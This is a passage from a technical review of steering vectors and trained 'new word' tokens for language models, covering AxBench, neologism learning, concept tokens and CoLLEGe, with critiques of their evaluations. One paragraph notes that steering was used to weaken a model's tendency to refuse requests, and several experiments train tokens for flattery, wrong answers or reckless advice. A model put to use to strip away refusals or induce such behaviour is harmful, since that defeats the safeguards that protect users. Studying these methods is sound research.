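| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

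These low averages mean that most responses scored 0 overall. The smallest overall score above 0 is 1, when all three judge scores are 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at most 24 percent of responses scored above 0. For SAE features, the limit is 16.5 percent. Increasing the strength didn't solve this, because it always made the model follow instructions less well. Prompting also improved most with a larger model, from about 0.7 on the 2B model to over 1.07 on the 9B model, while difference of means hardly changed.

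A linear classifier recognized concepts about as well as difference of means did, but its direction was much worse for steering. A direction can indicate that a concept is present even if later layers don't use that direction to produce the concept. The two gradient-trained vectors differed even more in how well they steered. Wu and colleagues trained the worse one at a fixed strength and then tested it at others, which may partly explain its poor results. They designed the other, ReFT-r1, to add its vector in proportion to how strongly the text already matches it, and it was the only single-vector method to come near fine-tuning.

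### What has changed since AxBench

The low ranking of SAEs no longer seems to hold in general. Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels were part of the cause, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling features differently. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic. For every tag, they looked for a feature that was active on posts with the tag and inactive on the rest, then kept the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums, but prompting still did better.

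The two sets of results are not directly comparable because Jørgensen and Hansen tested simple, popular topics, on which prompting also scored higher than on AxBench's concepts. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature. They say AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for each concept. Still, when Jørgensen and Hansen ran their procedure on 100 random features with the original labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench, so the improvement seems to come from the features and labels rather than from a more lenient test. Even with their original labels, the selected features steered better than random ones, which suggests that many SAE features have little influence on the output.

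Amplifying a mislabelled feature adds something other than the labelled concept to the text, and the benchmark records this as a failure to steer. The judge can also make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that contained the concept, or something very close to it, but received a concept score of 0.

### Steering 512 concepts

Davarmanesh and colleagues argue that many apparent failures come from extracting the direction carelessly. They used an existing set of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in some field, and people who love a particular place. Their prompts always put the instruction first, so they could measure the attention from each later token to the instruction. They treat this attention as a sign of how active the concept is at that token.

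They use the measurement in three ways. First, in each layer they take activations from the formatting token that attends most to the instruction. Second, they label each prompt that contains the instruction with its attention value (a "soft label") instead of 1, because the instruction affects some answers more than others. For example, being told to act afraid of snakes changes the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?". Prompts without the instruction get 0. They train a predictor of these labels from the activations, and the steering vector is the direction along which its predictions change most. Third, they rank layers by how often this attention is significantly higher than when they shuffle the attention values at random. For the 8B model, injecting at nearly all layers worked best.

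The average score on Llama 3.1 8B was 49.3 percent when the token was fixed in advance, as in earlier work. Choosing the token by attention raised it to 78.2 percent, and soft labels raised it to 94.8 percent. Better token choice also raised the score for plain difference of means from 42.1 to 74.4 percent, so much of the gain doesn't depend on the more elaborate predictor.

The 94.8 percent figure counts the best answer to each question from up to ten steering strengths, so it is not the success rate of one chosen strength. The researchers asked each steered model five questions per concept, to be answered in 20 words or less, and GPT-4o marked each answer 1 or 0. If ten attempts each succeeded independently a quarter of the time, at least one would succeed 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The real attempts are not independent, but the example illustrates how taking the best answer can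 raise the score. AxBench avoids this problem by evaluating the chosen strength on separate instructions. The gain from soft labels is more trustworthy than the 94.8 percent itself, because ordinary labels scored about 78 percent with the same range of strengths.

Soft labels also scored lower on larger models, with 83.0 percent on Llama 3.3 70B and 72.5 percent on Llama 3.1 70B. Ordinary labels scored 83.0 percent on Llama 3.1 70B. With three times as many prompts, the soft-label scores rose to 85.9 and 84.3 percent, respectively.

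The questions test whether an answer sounds right. When the researchers steered the model towards being a number theorist and asked what question had got it hooked, it mentioned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the distribution of primes. Those topics fit, but a 20-word answer can't show whether steering improved the model's reasoning about number theory.

Davarmanesh and colleagues also used their method to weaken a model's tendency to refuse requests, and they present this as an example of how steering can induce behaviour that prompting does not readily produce. This is an advantage over prompting, but it does not add a new concept, because the model could already answer the requests and had been trained to refuse them.

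### The same concept in another format

All of the tests above used open-ended questions in English. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether the vector for a concept stays the same when the language or format of the question changes. It used seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect, and presented each one through examples in English, in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

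The researchers built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads. For a function vector, they scrambled the examples in a prompt to remove the relation, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this made the right answer more likely, that head helped to cause the behaviour. They summed the outputs of the heads with the largest effects to get the function vector. For a concept vector, they summed the outputs of the heads that responded most similarly to prompts sharing a relation, even when the prompts had different formats.

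The two procedures picked almost entirely different heads, with no overlap among the top five in any of the four models. The function vectors, which drove behaviour, depended more on the format than on the relation. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when they came from different formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question were very similar even for different relations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

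Opiełka and colleagues tested steering on prompts that contained three pairs of antonyms, two translations into French and a final word with no answer. When that word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 percent and "sweet" 2 percent. Adding a function vector for antonyms taken from open questions in English raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts raised the probability of French antonyms instead. The one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with a bracket. Concept vectors from the same three kinds of prompt raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively.

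The French vector arguably did carry the concept of an antonym, since it produced antonyms in French. The bracket is harder to count as part of the concept. Here a real model showed the same problem as the formality coordinate in the toy example. The vector had a large effect on the output, but most of that effect had nothing to do with the concept.

Concept vectors could strengthen a relation already present in the prompt, but they usually had smaller effects than function vectors and did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Function vectors could introduce a relation, but they also carried over the prompt format. The evidence covers only simple word relations. Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that encode all seven relations at once, so a search for one relation at a time might find heads that can introduce a relation without the format.

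A test of whether a concept has been added should differ from the extraction prompts in language and format. AxBench extracts vectors from responses to instructions and also tests them on responses to instructions. The 512-concept study is a little more demanding, since it extracts vectors from opinions about general statements and tests them on personal questions, but both parts are in English and open-ended. A vector could score high on either test even if it represents something like "this concept, in an English chat answer".

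### Taking the direction from the same model

Experimenters add the vector and leave everything else alone, so a change in the output is good evidence that the vector caused it. But almost every vector here came from the model that received it. In the 512-concept study, experimenters could extract a concept's vector only if the instruction at the start of the prompt activated that concept. For difference of means in AxBench, the model only had to read about the concept in text it hadn't written, but it still had to represent the concept in some form. An SAE learns its features from the model's own activations. All these methods can make a model use a concept that it does not use by default, but they are not evidence that an injected vector can supply a concept that the model does not represent.

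If the concept were absent, extraction would not fail in an obvious way. In the toy model, if neither coordinate tracked the concept, the difference of means would contain only noise and whatever else distinguished the two sets of prompts. Rescaling it to length 1 would still produce a vector, and adding that vector with a large enough α would still change the text. Separate experiments are therefore needed to test whether steering breaks down on very rare concepts and how much it damages other behaviour.

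Finding the direction by gradient descent is less restricted, because the training signal comes from example responses rather than from the model's reaction to the concept. AxBench does not test whether gradient descent can supply a concept that the model does not represent, since the benchmark's concepts come from SAE features. The direction can also come from a second model that represents the concept, if one can translate it into the first model's activations.

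## Experiments that train a new word or a soft prompt

Training an input vector requires only example texts, so in principle it could supply a concept that the model does not represent. Most experiments so far have instead trained vectors for flattery, brevity or simple language, which the model can already produce when asked in English. They therefore mainly test how well one vector can replace an instruction.

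### From soft prompts to words

The approach goes back to prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant presented in 2021 in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. Its trained vectors are soft prompts in the usual sense. Hewitt and colleagues stress in their position paper that a neologism differs because users can decide when to use the vector and what to write around it. This allows harder tests, such as whether a word for brevity works after "not" and in sentences unlike those in its training data.

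One early experiment by Hewitt and colleagues did test a word far from its training data. They trained a word for variety on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using requests like "give me your third response" with the new word in place of "give". The chosen response was the third answer from a stronger model, which was shown its earlier answers and had to write a different one. The rejected response was that model's second answer. They then asked Gemma to pick an integer from 1 to 9. Normally it picked 5 or 7 so often that even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen target only about 20 percent of the time. With the new word in the request, its guesses varied much more.

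Picking a number is very different from answering an open-ended question, so some general effect of the word seems to have carried over. But an arbitrary vector in the same position might also have disrupted Gemma's preference for 5 and 7, and the only baselines were the unmodified model and random guessing.

### The training procedure

The later experiments by Hewitt and colleagues use Gemma-3-4B-IT and questions from LIMA, a collection of varied instructions. For a concept c, the procedure is:

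1. Add an entry ~c to the vocabulary and give it the input vector of a neutral word, "accurate" or "single", as a starting point.
2. Take 700 LIMA questions and append "Give me a ~c answer." to each.
3. Have a stronger model answer each question three times with an English instruction in place of that sentence, such as "Be as concise as possible." These are the chosen responses. The rejected responses show the default behaviour.
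4. Train the vector of ~c by gradient descent, using a loss that compares the chosen and rejected responses.

The English instruction never appears in training, so the vector's meaning comes only from the responses. The researchers block ~c from Gemma's output, so it can appear only in the input.

The loss, called APO-up, measures progress from the starting vector e₀. Let G(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response y:

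G(y) = log p(y | x, e) − log p(y | x, e₀).

The loss for one example is then

−log σ(β[G(chosen) − G(rejected)]) − log σ(β G(chosen)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and β is a constant. The first term falls when the chosen response gains more than the rejected one. The second falls when the chosen response becomes more likely than it was at the start. (Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign where the first term should subtract the starting model's preference. Their verbal description fits the minus sign, which *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* prints.)

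The loss includes the second term because the first can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Before training, each term equals log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.2 and a training step lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 30. The first term drops to 0.02, although Gemma is now less likely to write either response. The second term rises to 2.13, so the total goes up from 1.39 to 2.15 and gradient descent avoids the step. In the early experiments, training without the second term made both responses less likely, and the generated text degenerated.

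### Seven simple concepts

After training, the researchers asked Gemma 100 different LIMA questions with the same sentence at the end. They scored three concepts by counting words or sentences and one by the percentage of words that were "like". Gemini-2.5-Pro, a stronger Google model, rated the remaining three from 1 to 10.

| Concept | Default | Chosen responses | With the new word | Gap closed |
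|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% |
| Short text (words) | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answer (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The last column is

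gap closed = (score with the word − default score) / (target score − default score),

where the target is the average of the chosen responses. For long text, the gap is 1,511.7 − 778.0 = 733.7 words. The new word added 1,045.9 − 778.0 = 267.9 words, which is about 36 percent of it. The average over all seven concepts is 92 percent, and without long text it would be 101 percent.

It isn't clear why long text did so badly. When the researchers replaced the word with a paragraph of English instructions to write in exhaustive detail, Gemma closed only 39 percent of the gap, so the problem may be the small model's limited ability to write at length rather than the vector.

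Closing 100 percent of the gap means only that two averages match. A figure above 100 percent is an overshoot, not a better result, since answers of 54 words are further from the examples than answers of 90 words would be. The score also doesn't measure whether a short reply still answers the question, so an empty reply to every question would close 113 percent of the gap for short text.

The choice of loss mattered for some concepts. Training only on the probability of the chosen responses lowered the average from 92 to 70 percent. Most of the drop came from "like" (103 to 30 percent), flattery (103 to 65) and long text (37 to 4), while the words for short text, single sentences and wrong answers did about as well or better. Plain likelihood may work poorly for a concept like frequent use of "like" because most words in those responses carry no information about it, and comparison with a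 rejected response to the same question helps training discount them.

Teaching Gemma the concept in the prompt, with ten examples of accepted and rejected answers, closed 46 percent of the gap on average for the five concepts tested, compared with about 100 percent for the trained words. The trained words had 2,100 examples, though, and larger models learned much more from ten. Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96 percent of the gap and Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 86 percent. This suggests that training a vector is most useful for a model that is poor at learning from its prompt.

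Five more concepts, including references to islands and different forms of the word "write", came from AxBench, the steering benchmark that scores each response from 0 to 2. Gemma itself generated the chosen responses from a prompt that described the concept. The new word then replaced the description in the same prompt. It scored between 1.54 and 1.91, averaging 1.79, compared with 1.82 for the description and 0.11 for a prompt that didn't mention the concept.

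These scores are far above those of the steering vectors in AxBench, but they don't show that a trained word works better than injection. The model and the judge were different, there were only five concepts, and each word had about 2,000 positive training examples instead of 72.

### Long vectors and unfamiliar sentences

Training tended to produce vectors with unusually large norms, and the researchers worried about how these would behave in the model. One plausible problem is that surrounding words have less influence on a long vector, so a preceding "not" might have little effect. Each layer works from a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so what it adds doesn't grow with the length of the vector already there. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a word vector of length 1 changes its direction by 45 degrees, but the same addition changes the direction of a word vector of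 length 10 by less than 6 degrees.

The new words depended on the training sentence more than they should have if their vectors had captured the concepts. On five of the simple concepts, they closed an average of 101 percent of the gap in the training sentence. The average fell to 75 percent across a set of requests with one new word that also included paraphrases such as "Answer in a ~c manner", and to 52 percent when a request contained two new words ("Give me a ~c₁ and ~c₂ answer").

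Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained new vectors on 16 sentence patterns, six of them negated, for about ten times as many steps. The score for single-word requests rose to 96 percent and the score for two words to 76 percent. To keep the vectors short, they also added a penalty to the loss,

0.1 × max(length of e − 1, 0),

which is zero until the vector's length exceeds 1. This raised the average over all kinds of request from 86 to 89 percent. With the penalty, single-word requests reached 105 percent, but requests with two words fell back to 54 percent, so it is only a partial remedy.

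For negated requests, the researchers subtract the gap closed from 100, so a new word that had no effect would score 100 percent. The original vectors scored 76 percent, so asking for an answer that was *not* ~c still closed about a quarter of the gap. Vectors trained on all 16 patterns scored 89 percent without the penalty and 91 percent with it.

A fixed limit of 1 is also somewhat arbitrary, because input vectors have different typical lengths in different models. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, set the limit at the median length of the vectors in the model's own vocabulary. They train words for undesired traits such as reckless advice. Some training examples request a ~c answer, while in others the model has to name the behaviour in a text, say whether a text contains ~c, decide which of two texts contains more of it, or choose the change that would remove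 it. These extra tasks specify the concept more strictly, because a vector that only triggers a style of answer won't help the model recognize that style in someone else's text. They also train an output vector so that the model can write the word.

### Short, numerical and likely answers

The most unusual concept in the work of Hewitt and colleagues is a "likely" answer, defined as one to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. The log probability had to be higher by an average of at least 0.03 nats (natural-log units) per byte of text. People can't recognize such an answer by reading it, and it is unclear whether Gemma represents anything like this concept.

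One experiment trained new words for likely answers, short answers and answers containing more numbers together. An example could teach several words at once, so a short answer that was also likely served as an example for "short", for "likely" and for the two combined. The baseline was few-shot prompting with five training examples in the prompt. The score for a single concept is the share of answers that meet its criterion, and the score for a combination is the harmonic mean of those shares.

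| Request | Few-shot prompting | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.922 | 0.736 |
| Numerical | 0.977 | 0.969 |
| Likely | 0.281 | 0.667 |
| Short and numerical | 0.570 | 0.548 |
| Short and likely | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.195 | 0.370 |
| All three | 0.387 | 0.482 |

The trained words did much better than few-shot prompting on "likely" and on two of its combinations. Few-shot prompting was clearly better on "short" and slightly better on the other three requests.

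A vector that meant little more than "short" could have produced most of the 0.667, so the result may not show that the model acquired a strange new concept. When prompts used the trained word for "short" and asked only for a short answer, 72 percent of the answers were likely, a higher share than the word for "likely" achieved. When prompts asked for "likely" answers, 63 percent of the answers were short.

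Hewitt and colleagues reply that only 4 percent of answers were short when they asked for numerical and likely ones. Adding "likely" to a request for numerical answers raised the share of likely ones from 10 to 24 percent without making more of them short, so the word isn't just a synonym for "short". Gemma learned something besides shortness, but its effect is much smaller than the headline figure, and nobody has identified what it is. The researchers think Gemma learned part of the meaning of "likely" from the short examples.

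### A new word or a small change to the weights

If the goal is only to change a model's behaviour, the usual alternative to training a new word is fine-tuning. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, a paper from Columbia University, compares the two on Mistral 7B Instruct. The researchers trained one word, ~short, for answers of under 50 words and another, ~kidmode, for answers suited to schoolchildren. They also fine-tuned the model on the same responses with LoRA. Each new word has 4,096 trainable numbers, while each LoRA correction has about 3.4 million.

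The word ~short closed 95.5 percent of the gap, with answers averaging 53 words. The LoRA model's answers averaged 346 words, longer than the unmodified model's 303, so its gap closed was −16.5 percent. Its average was high because it repeated itself on some questions until it reached the length limit; its median answer had 75.5 words. For ~kidmode, the new word closed 69.2 percent of the gap and LoRA closed 60.3 percent.

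The experiment shows that one vector can do a lot, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that new words outperform fine-tuning under a matched setup. A learning rate that suits the 4,096 numbers in a new word may be a bad choice for the 3.4 million in LoRA, and a LoRA model that repeats itself has probably been trained badly. The paper acknowledges that it did not look for good fine-tuning settings. The settings weren't fully matched either, since ~kidmode was trained for ten passes through the data and LoRA for five.

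They did check answer quality, which the gap closed doesn't measure. GPT-4o-mini rated the accuracy and relevance of every answer, and the median was 9 out of 10 for all methods. The new words had slightly higher averages than LoRA, so the short answers were evidently not empty. When one request used both words, answers stayed fairly short, at 82 words, but the gap closed for ~kidmode fell from 69.2 to 23.4 percent. The researchers had trained the two words separately, whereas Hewitt and colleagues trained "short", "numerical" and "likely" together.

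### Training on definitions

People often learn a concept from its definition, and a new token can also be trained on definitions instead of examples of a behaviour. In the Concept Tokens method, Sastre and Rosá collect several definitions of a concept, replace its name with a new token everywhere, and train the token's input vector so that the frozen model predicts the resulting text as well as possible. The training text contains no questions paired with desired answers.

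When training on a single definition that begins with the token, the best vector is one that makes the model recite that definition. With several definitions, the vector has to be a compromise. If two of them start with the token and then continue differently, the model can at best give each continuation a probability of one half. Sastre and Rosá hypothesize that the best compromise is the vector that best captures the original concept.

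The argument explains why the vector can't store one text, but not why it should learn the concept instead. Encoding anything the definitions have in common will lower the loss, and meaning is only part of what they share. GPT-5 wrote all the definitions of hallucination and recasting, and in the published excerpts nearly every sentence repeats the term, usually as its first word. A vector could improve the predictions by encoding this odd style. The definitions also weren't the only supervision, because the researchers chose the learning rate and training length by looking at behaviour on about ten hand-picked prompts.

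In the hallucination test, telling the model not to generate the token made it decline to answer more often, which removed 30 percent of its correct answers but only 24 percent of its false ones. The plain English instruction "Do not generate hallucinations" left fewer false answers than the token (19.1 against 21.9 percent) but also fewer correct ones (15.5 against 17.6 percent). The word was not new to the model, so the token added nothing that was missing. Sastre and Rosá suspect that the model can't predict which of its answers will be false, in which case no way of expressing the concept would make it more selective.

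Their test in language teaching is more interesting because the ordinary word works badly. Recasting means repeating a learner's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake, so that "she like reading" gets the reply "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy?" The test used 306 short answers written by Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained a mistake. The model had to reply to each as a tutor and ask a follow-up question. Human annotators classified all the replies.

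| Instruction to the tutor | Recasts (answers with mistakes) | Explicit corrections (answers with mistakes) | Any correction (answers without mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of correcting | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Use the new token's technique | 62% | 26% | 54% |
| Do not use the new token's technique | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Use the recasting technique | 17% | 78% | 70% |
| Full definitions, then use recasting | 94% | 6% | 90% |

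When the instruction named recasting, the model mostly corrected mistakes explicitly, which recasting is supposed to avoid. With the trained token, it recast far more often, so training on the definitions conveyed something that the English word did not. Putting the full definitions in the prompt worked even better on answers with mistakes, but the model then "corrected" nearly every sentence that was already right. It also asked a follow-up question only 63 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent with the token.

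Sastre and Rosá see this as a trade-off, since the token has a weaker effect but leaves the other instructions intact. The token may not have conveyed when to recast, however. Compared with no instruction, it raised the overall rate of correction by 41 percentage points on answers with mistakes and by 46 points on answers without any. It made the tutor more likely to correct answers in general, much as the hallucination token made the model more likely to decline in general.

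### Compared with writing the instruction out

A trained word is of limited use if an ordinary instruction works as well. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* also tested Mistral with the English instructions that had produced the training data. For short answers, the instruction closed 94.8 percent of the gap and the new word closed 95.5 percent. For child-friendly answers, the instruction did better, at 85.7 percent compared with 69.2 percent. These results and the near tie on AxBench suggest that a new word works about as well as an instruction the model can follow. There is no such comparison for the seven simple concepts on Gemma.

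New words help more when a model can't follow the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for answers within a set range, such as 600 to 1,000 words, and on their test questions it never wrote enough. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained word, many more answers fell within the range. One answer, a tiramisu recipe, reached the required length with tips, variations and troubleshooting advice, but it listed ladyfingers as an ingredient and never used them in the steps. Counting words doesn't detect this kind of mistake. Gemma 2B's recipe without the trained word had mistakes too, so the word may not have caused this one.

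LLM judges can give misleading scores for other reasons. GPT-4o-mini wrote the child-friendly responses for ~kidmode and also judged how child-friendly Mistral's answers were, so a vector that picked up GPT-4o-mini's style might score well because of that style. A judge rating how wrong an answer is may give gibberish as high a score as a plausible falsehood. The recasting test used human annotators, which avoided the problem of a model judging text in its own style, but they too assessed only the output.

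A trained word and an English instruction can get the same score but differ in effects that the score doesn't measure. Hewitt reports in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the trained word gives Gemma's answers a terse tone that an English request for a single-sentence answer doesn't. All the training responses for that word were very terse. The tone is an extra effect of the examples if the original concept is defined as "an answer of one sentence", but if the examples define the concept, the tone is part of it and the English instruction misses some of the meaning.

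## Tests with concepts the model has never met

In most of the earlier experiments, the model already had the concept. A stricter test starts with a concept the model lacks. Several experiments come close, but each omits at least one important control.

### What the test requires

The experimenter has to show that the concept was absent. Inventing it guarantees that the model has never read about it, but the model can still guess a lot from an invented name. People who have never heard of the Austral Tower can guess that it is a tall building somewhere in the south, and a language model probably can too. The experimenter should therefore also give the test questions to the unmodified model, with only the name to go on, and not credit the vector for anything that model gets right.

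The test must also include uses of the concept that do not appear in the training text. The article about the Austral Tower gives its opening date as 25 August 1925, so a model that answers "1925" may only be repeating a string. The model has to use the date to work out whether someone who died in 1920 could have attended the opening.

Finally, the same frozen model should answer the questions with the full definition in its prompt. If it fails even then, the questions are too hard for it, and its failure with the vector is little evidence that the vector is at fault. If it succeeds with the definition but not with the vector, the frozen weights can use the concept, but the vector has lost part of it.

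### The Eiffel Tower and the Austral Tower

Sastre and Rosá trained one input vector for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Austral Tower, a fictional tower in Montevideo, Uruguay. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the same kind of training as for hallucination and recasting. For the Eiffel Tower, the training text was the entire Wikipedia article, with the new token replacing the name. For the Austral Tower, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a false 35-page Wikipedia-style article that was consistent with itself and with Uruguayan history. In this article, the researchers kept the tower's name in brackets after each occurrence of the new token so that the model could learn the name.

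They cut both articles into chunks that each contained the token exactly once, in varying positions, and then tried ten prompts with each vector: two for facts, two for summaries, four for some other use of the concept and two for analogies.

| Prompt | Eiffel Tower vector | Austral Tower vector |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | Correct | Invented builder with a plausible Uruguayan name |
| Where is it? | Correct | Correct, with invented details |
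| Tell me everything about it | Accurate summary | Large tower in Montevideo, with invented specifics such as height, date and architect |
| Summarize it in one line | Accurate | Right in general, wrong height |
| Make a joke about it | Joke about the tower's "angle" | Almost the same joke |
| What could compete with it? | Famous landmarks | A newly invented tower |
| Why is it attractive? | Factual reasons | Reasons consistent with the article |
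| In which city is the landmark you would rather visit? | Paris | New York |
| City analogy | Statue of Liberty | Statue of Liberty |
| Materials analogy | Cathedral | Cathedral |

The Eiffel Tower vector did well throughout, but it only had to select facts that Llama's weights already hold, as the tower's name would. The Austral Tower vector had to supply the facts itself, and it supplied only a rough idea of a large, famous tower connected with Montevideo. Even the city was uncertain. The question about which landmark to visit offered the Eiffel Tower as the alternative, so Montevideo and Paris would both have been sensible answers. The model answered New York, and it gave Buenos Aires a higher probability than Montevideo.

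Some of the successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the city analogy, the model must name what is to New York as the tower is to Montevideo. The prompt mentions Montevideo, so a vector that meant only "landmark" could lead to the Statue of Liberty. The two vectors also produced the same answer to the materials analogy and nearly the same joke. These prompts can't distinguish a vector for the Austral Tower from a vector for famous towers in general. Questions about the builder, the height and the date could distinguish them, but the model answered those incorrectly.

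The training objective probably explains much of this pattern. Encoding "monument in Montevideo" makes almost every chunk easier to predict, while encoding the architect's name helps with only a few.

It's less clear that one vector has no room for the details. Kuratov and colleagues made a single vector reproduce 1,568 tokens. The 35-page article is probably more than ten times as long, but Sastre and Rosá also made only three passes through it, compared with at least 200 for their other concepts, though they used a learning rate 100 times as high for the article. Longer training or several vectors might have preserved more. Sastre and Rosá conclude that such a vector acts as a "semantic/behavioral attractor" rather than a reliable store of new facts. That describes this vector fairly, but one training run on one invented tower can't show that it's true in general.

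The study is explicitly qualitative. It gives the researchers' descriptions of the answers to ten prompts, with no scores, and leaves out the two comparisons that would help most. The first is how Llama answers when given only the Austral Tower's name. The researchers assume that Llama knew nothing about the tower, which is surely true of the builder and the height but not obviously true of the general location. The second is how Llama answers with the article in its prompt, a comparison they did make for hallucination and recasting. The results therefore can't show how much of the gist came from the name, or how much Llama would have got right with the article in its prompt.

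### A new word learned from pictures

In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) ran a much better controlled experiment on a much simpler concept. They adapted a 1958 test in which the psychologist Jean Berko showed children an imaginary creature called a wug to find out whether they could form the plural. Studdiford and Misra added one vector for "wug" and one for "wugs" to two sizes of Qwen3-VL, which accepts images as well as text. They trained only these two vectors, using 30 short examples. The models never received the spelling, so they couldn't infer the plural from the final *s*.

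The researchers trained some pairs of vectors on sentences that show whether the word is singular or plural, such as "The wug shook its tail" and "The wugs shook their tails". For other pairs, only pictures showed this. The caption "Look at the wug" came with an image of one creature, and the same caption with the other word came with an image of two. The researchers had an image generator draw the creatures using a different invented name, "snarple", because illustrations of Berko's wug are probably in the training data.

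The test used only text. After a phrase like "The tiny wug behind the chairs", the model should give "jumps" a higher probability than "jump", even though the nearest noun is plural. With vectors trained on pictures of the snarple, the smaller model chose the right verb 74.4 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. It scored 67.4 percent with vectors trained on pictures of another creature and 69.5 percent with vectors trained on plain pink blobs. Both models stayed above chance with up to three distracting nouns before the verb, but they did worse than with real nouns.

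This meets the requirement for held-out uses unusually well. The two words had identical captions, so the vectors couldn't have picked up verb forms from the training text. Their effect on verbs in the test therefore can't be explained by recitation.

The researchers also examined how the new vectors worked. They subtracted the average input vector of 500 plural nouns from the average for their singular forms, then measured how far each new vector moved along the resulting direction during training. Training on pictures moved the vector for "wug" 0.164 towards the singular nouns and the one for "wugs" 0.118 towards the plurals. Training on text moved them in the same directions by 0.088 and 0.051. Before adding the words, the researchers had also found interventions on the model's activations that changed which verb form it preferred after real nouns. The same interventions generally worked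 on the new words, with no significant difference between words learned from pictures and words learned from text.

The training connected each new word to grammatical number, a distinction the model already represented. In this respect the result resembles the Eiffel Tower example more than the Austral Tower one. The snarple itself was the new concept, and number agreement doesn't depend on what a snarple looks like. A stricter test would require the model to tell a snarple from the other creature in new pictures, or to answer questions about a snarple's body without a picture.

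### Networks that write the vector

Training a vector by gradient descent must be repeated for every concept. *CoLLEGe* (Teehan, Lake and Ren, 2024) instead trains a second network to produce vectors directly from a few example sentences. This network processes each sentence with the new word blanked out, averages over the tokens and then over the sentences, and converts the average into an input vector and an output vector for a frozen LLaMA-2 7B.

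To train this network, Teehan and colleagues replaced ordinary words with a new token. The network received a few sentences containing the token, and the loss measured how well LLaMA then predicted another passage that contained it. Other loss terms rewarded the network when LLaMA processed that passage much as it would have with the real word. Early versions produced unusually long vectors, a problem Hewitt and colleagues also had later. Teehan and colleagues suspected this happened because every training passage contained the new word, so they added passages without it.

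One test used 44 vocabulary questions from a preparation book for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. It treated every answer option as an unknown word, with example sentences written by GPT-4. In another test, the model had to choose which of four slang terms matched a definition, with real tweets as the examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the prompting baseline, LLaMA's prompt included the example sentences, and the new word had a random vector.

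| Test | CoLLEGe vector | Sentences in the prompt | One step of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE, one sentence (chance 8.1) | 35.0 | 13.9 | 6.8 |
| GRE, four sentences | 44.5 | 21.8 | 6.8 |
| Slang, one tweet (chance 25) | 49.3 | 41.0 | 32.2 |
| Slang, four tweets | 60.0 | 53.8 | 34.5 |

The vector worked better than a prompt containing the sentences it came from, but that prompt used a random vector for the new word. This is a strange choice, and an ordinary made-up spelling might have worked better. The test also used LLaMA-2, a small model from 2023, and Hewitt and colleagues found that larger models learn much more from examples in the prompt. The comparison with ordinary training used only one step of gradient descent, which is hardly a fair trial, although Teehan and colleagues say that many steps made the results worse.

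The GRE words were real words with changed spellings. With the ordinary spellings restored, LLaMA answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, so it already represented most of those concepts. Training the vector therefore meant identifying which known concept the sentences described. The slang terms are closer to unseen concepts, because many of the tweets were from 2022 and 2023, but a slang term often just renames something familiar.

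When LLaMA defined the new words, it made mistakes like those with the Austral Tower. It defined *Wynnea americana*, a fungus shaped like a cluster of rabbit ears, as "a plant that resembles a mushroom". The example sentence mentioned only a delicate thing sprouting from the forest floor, so the vector could hardly have contained more. But Teehan and colleagues list the loss of precise details as a general limitation, and say that even with more sentences the vectors did not fully match those of ordinary words.

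Some later work has moved away from frozen models. Studdiford and Misra mention CoLLEGe and a 2025 method by Wentao Wang and colleagues, *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, but deliberately used neither. If a second network produces the vector, or special training prepares the model to learn new words, success no longer shows what the original model could do by itself.

### Facts from a knowledge graph

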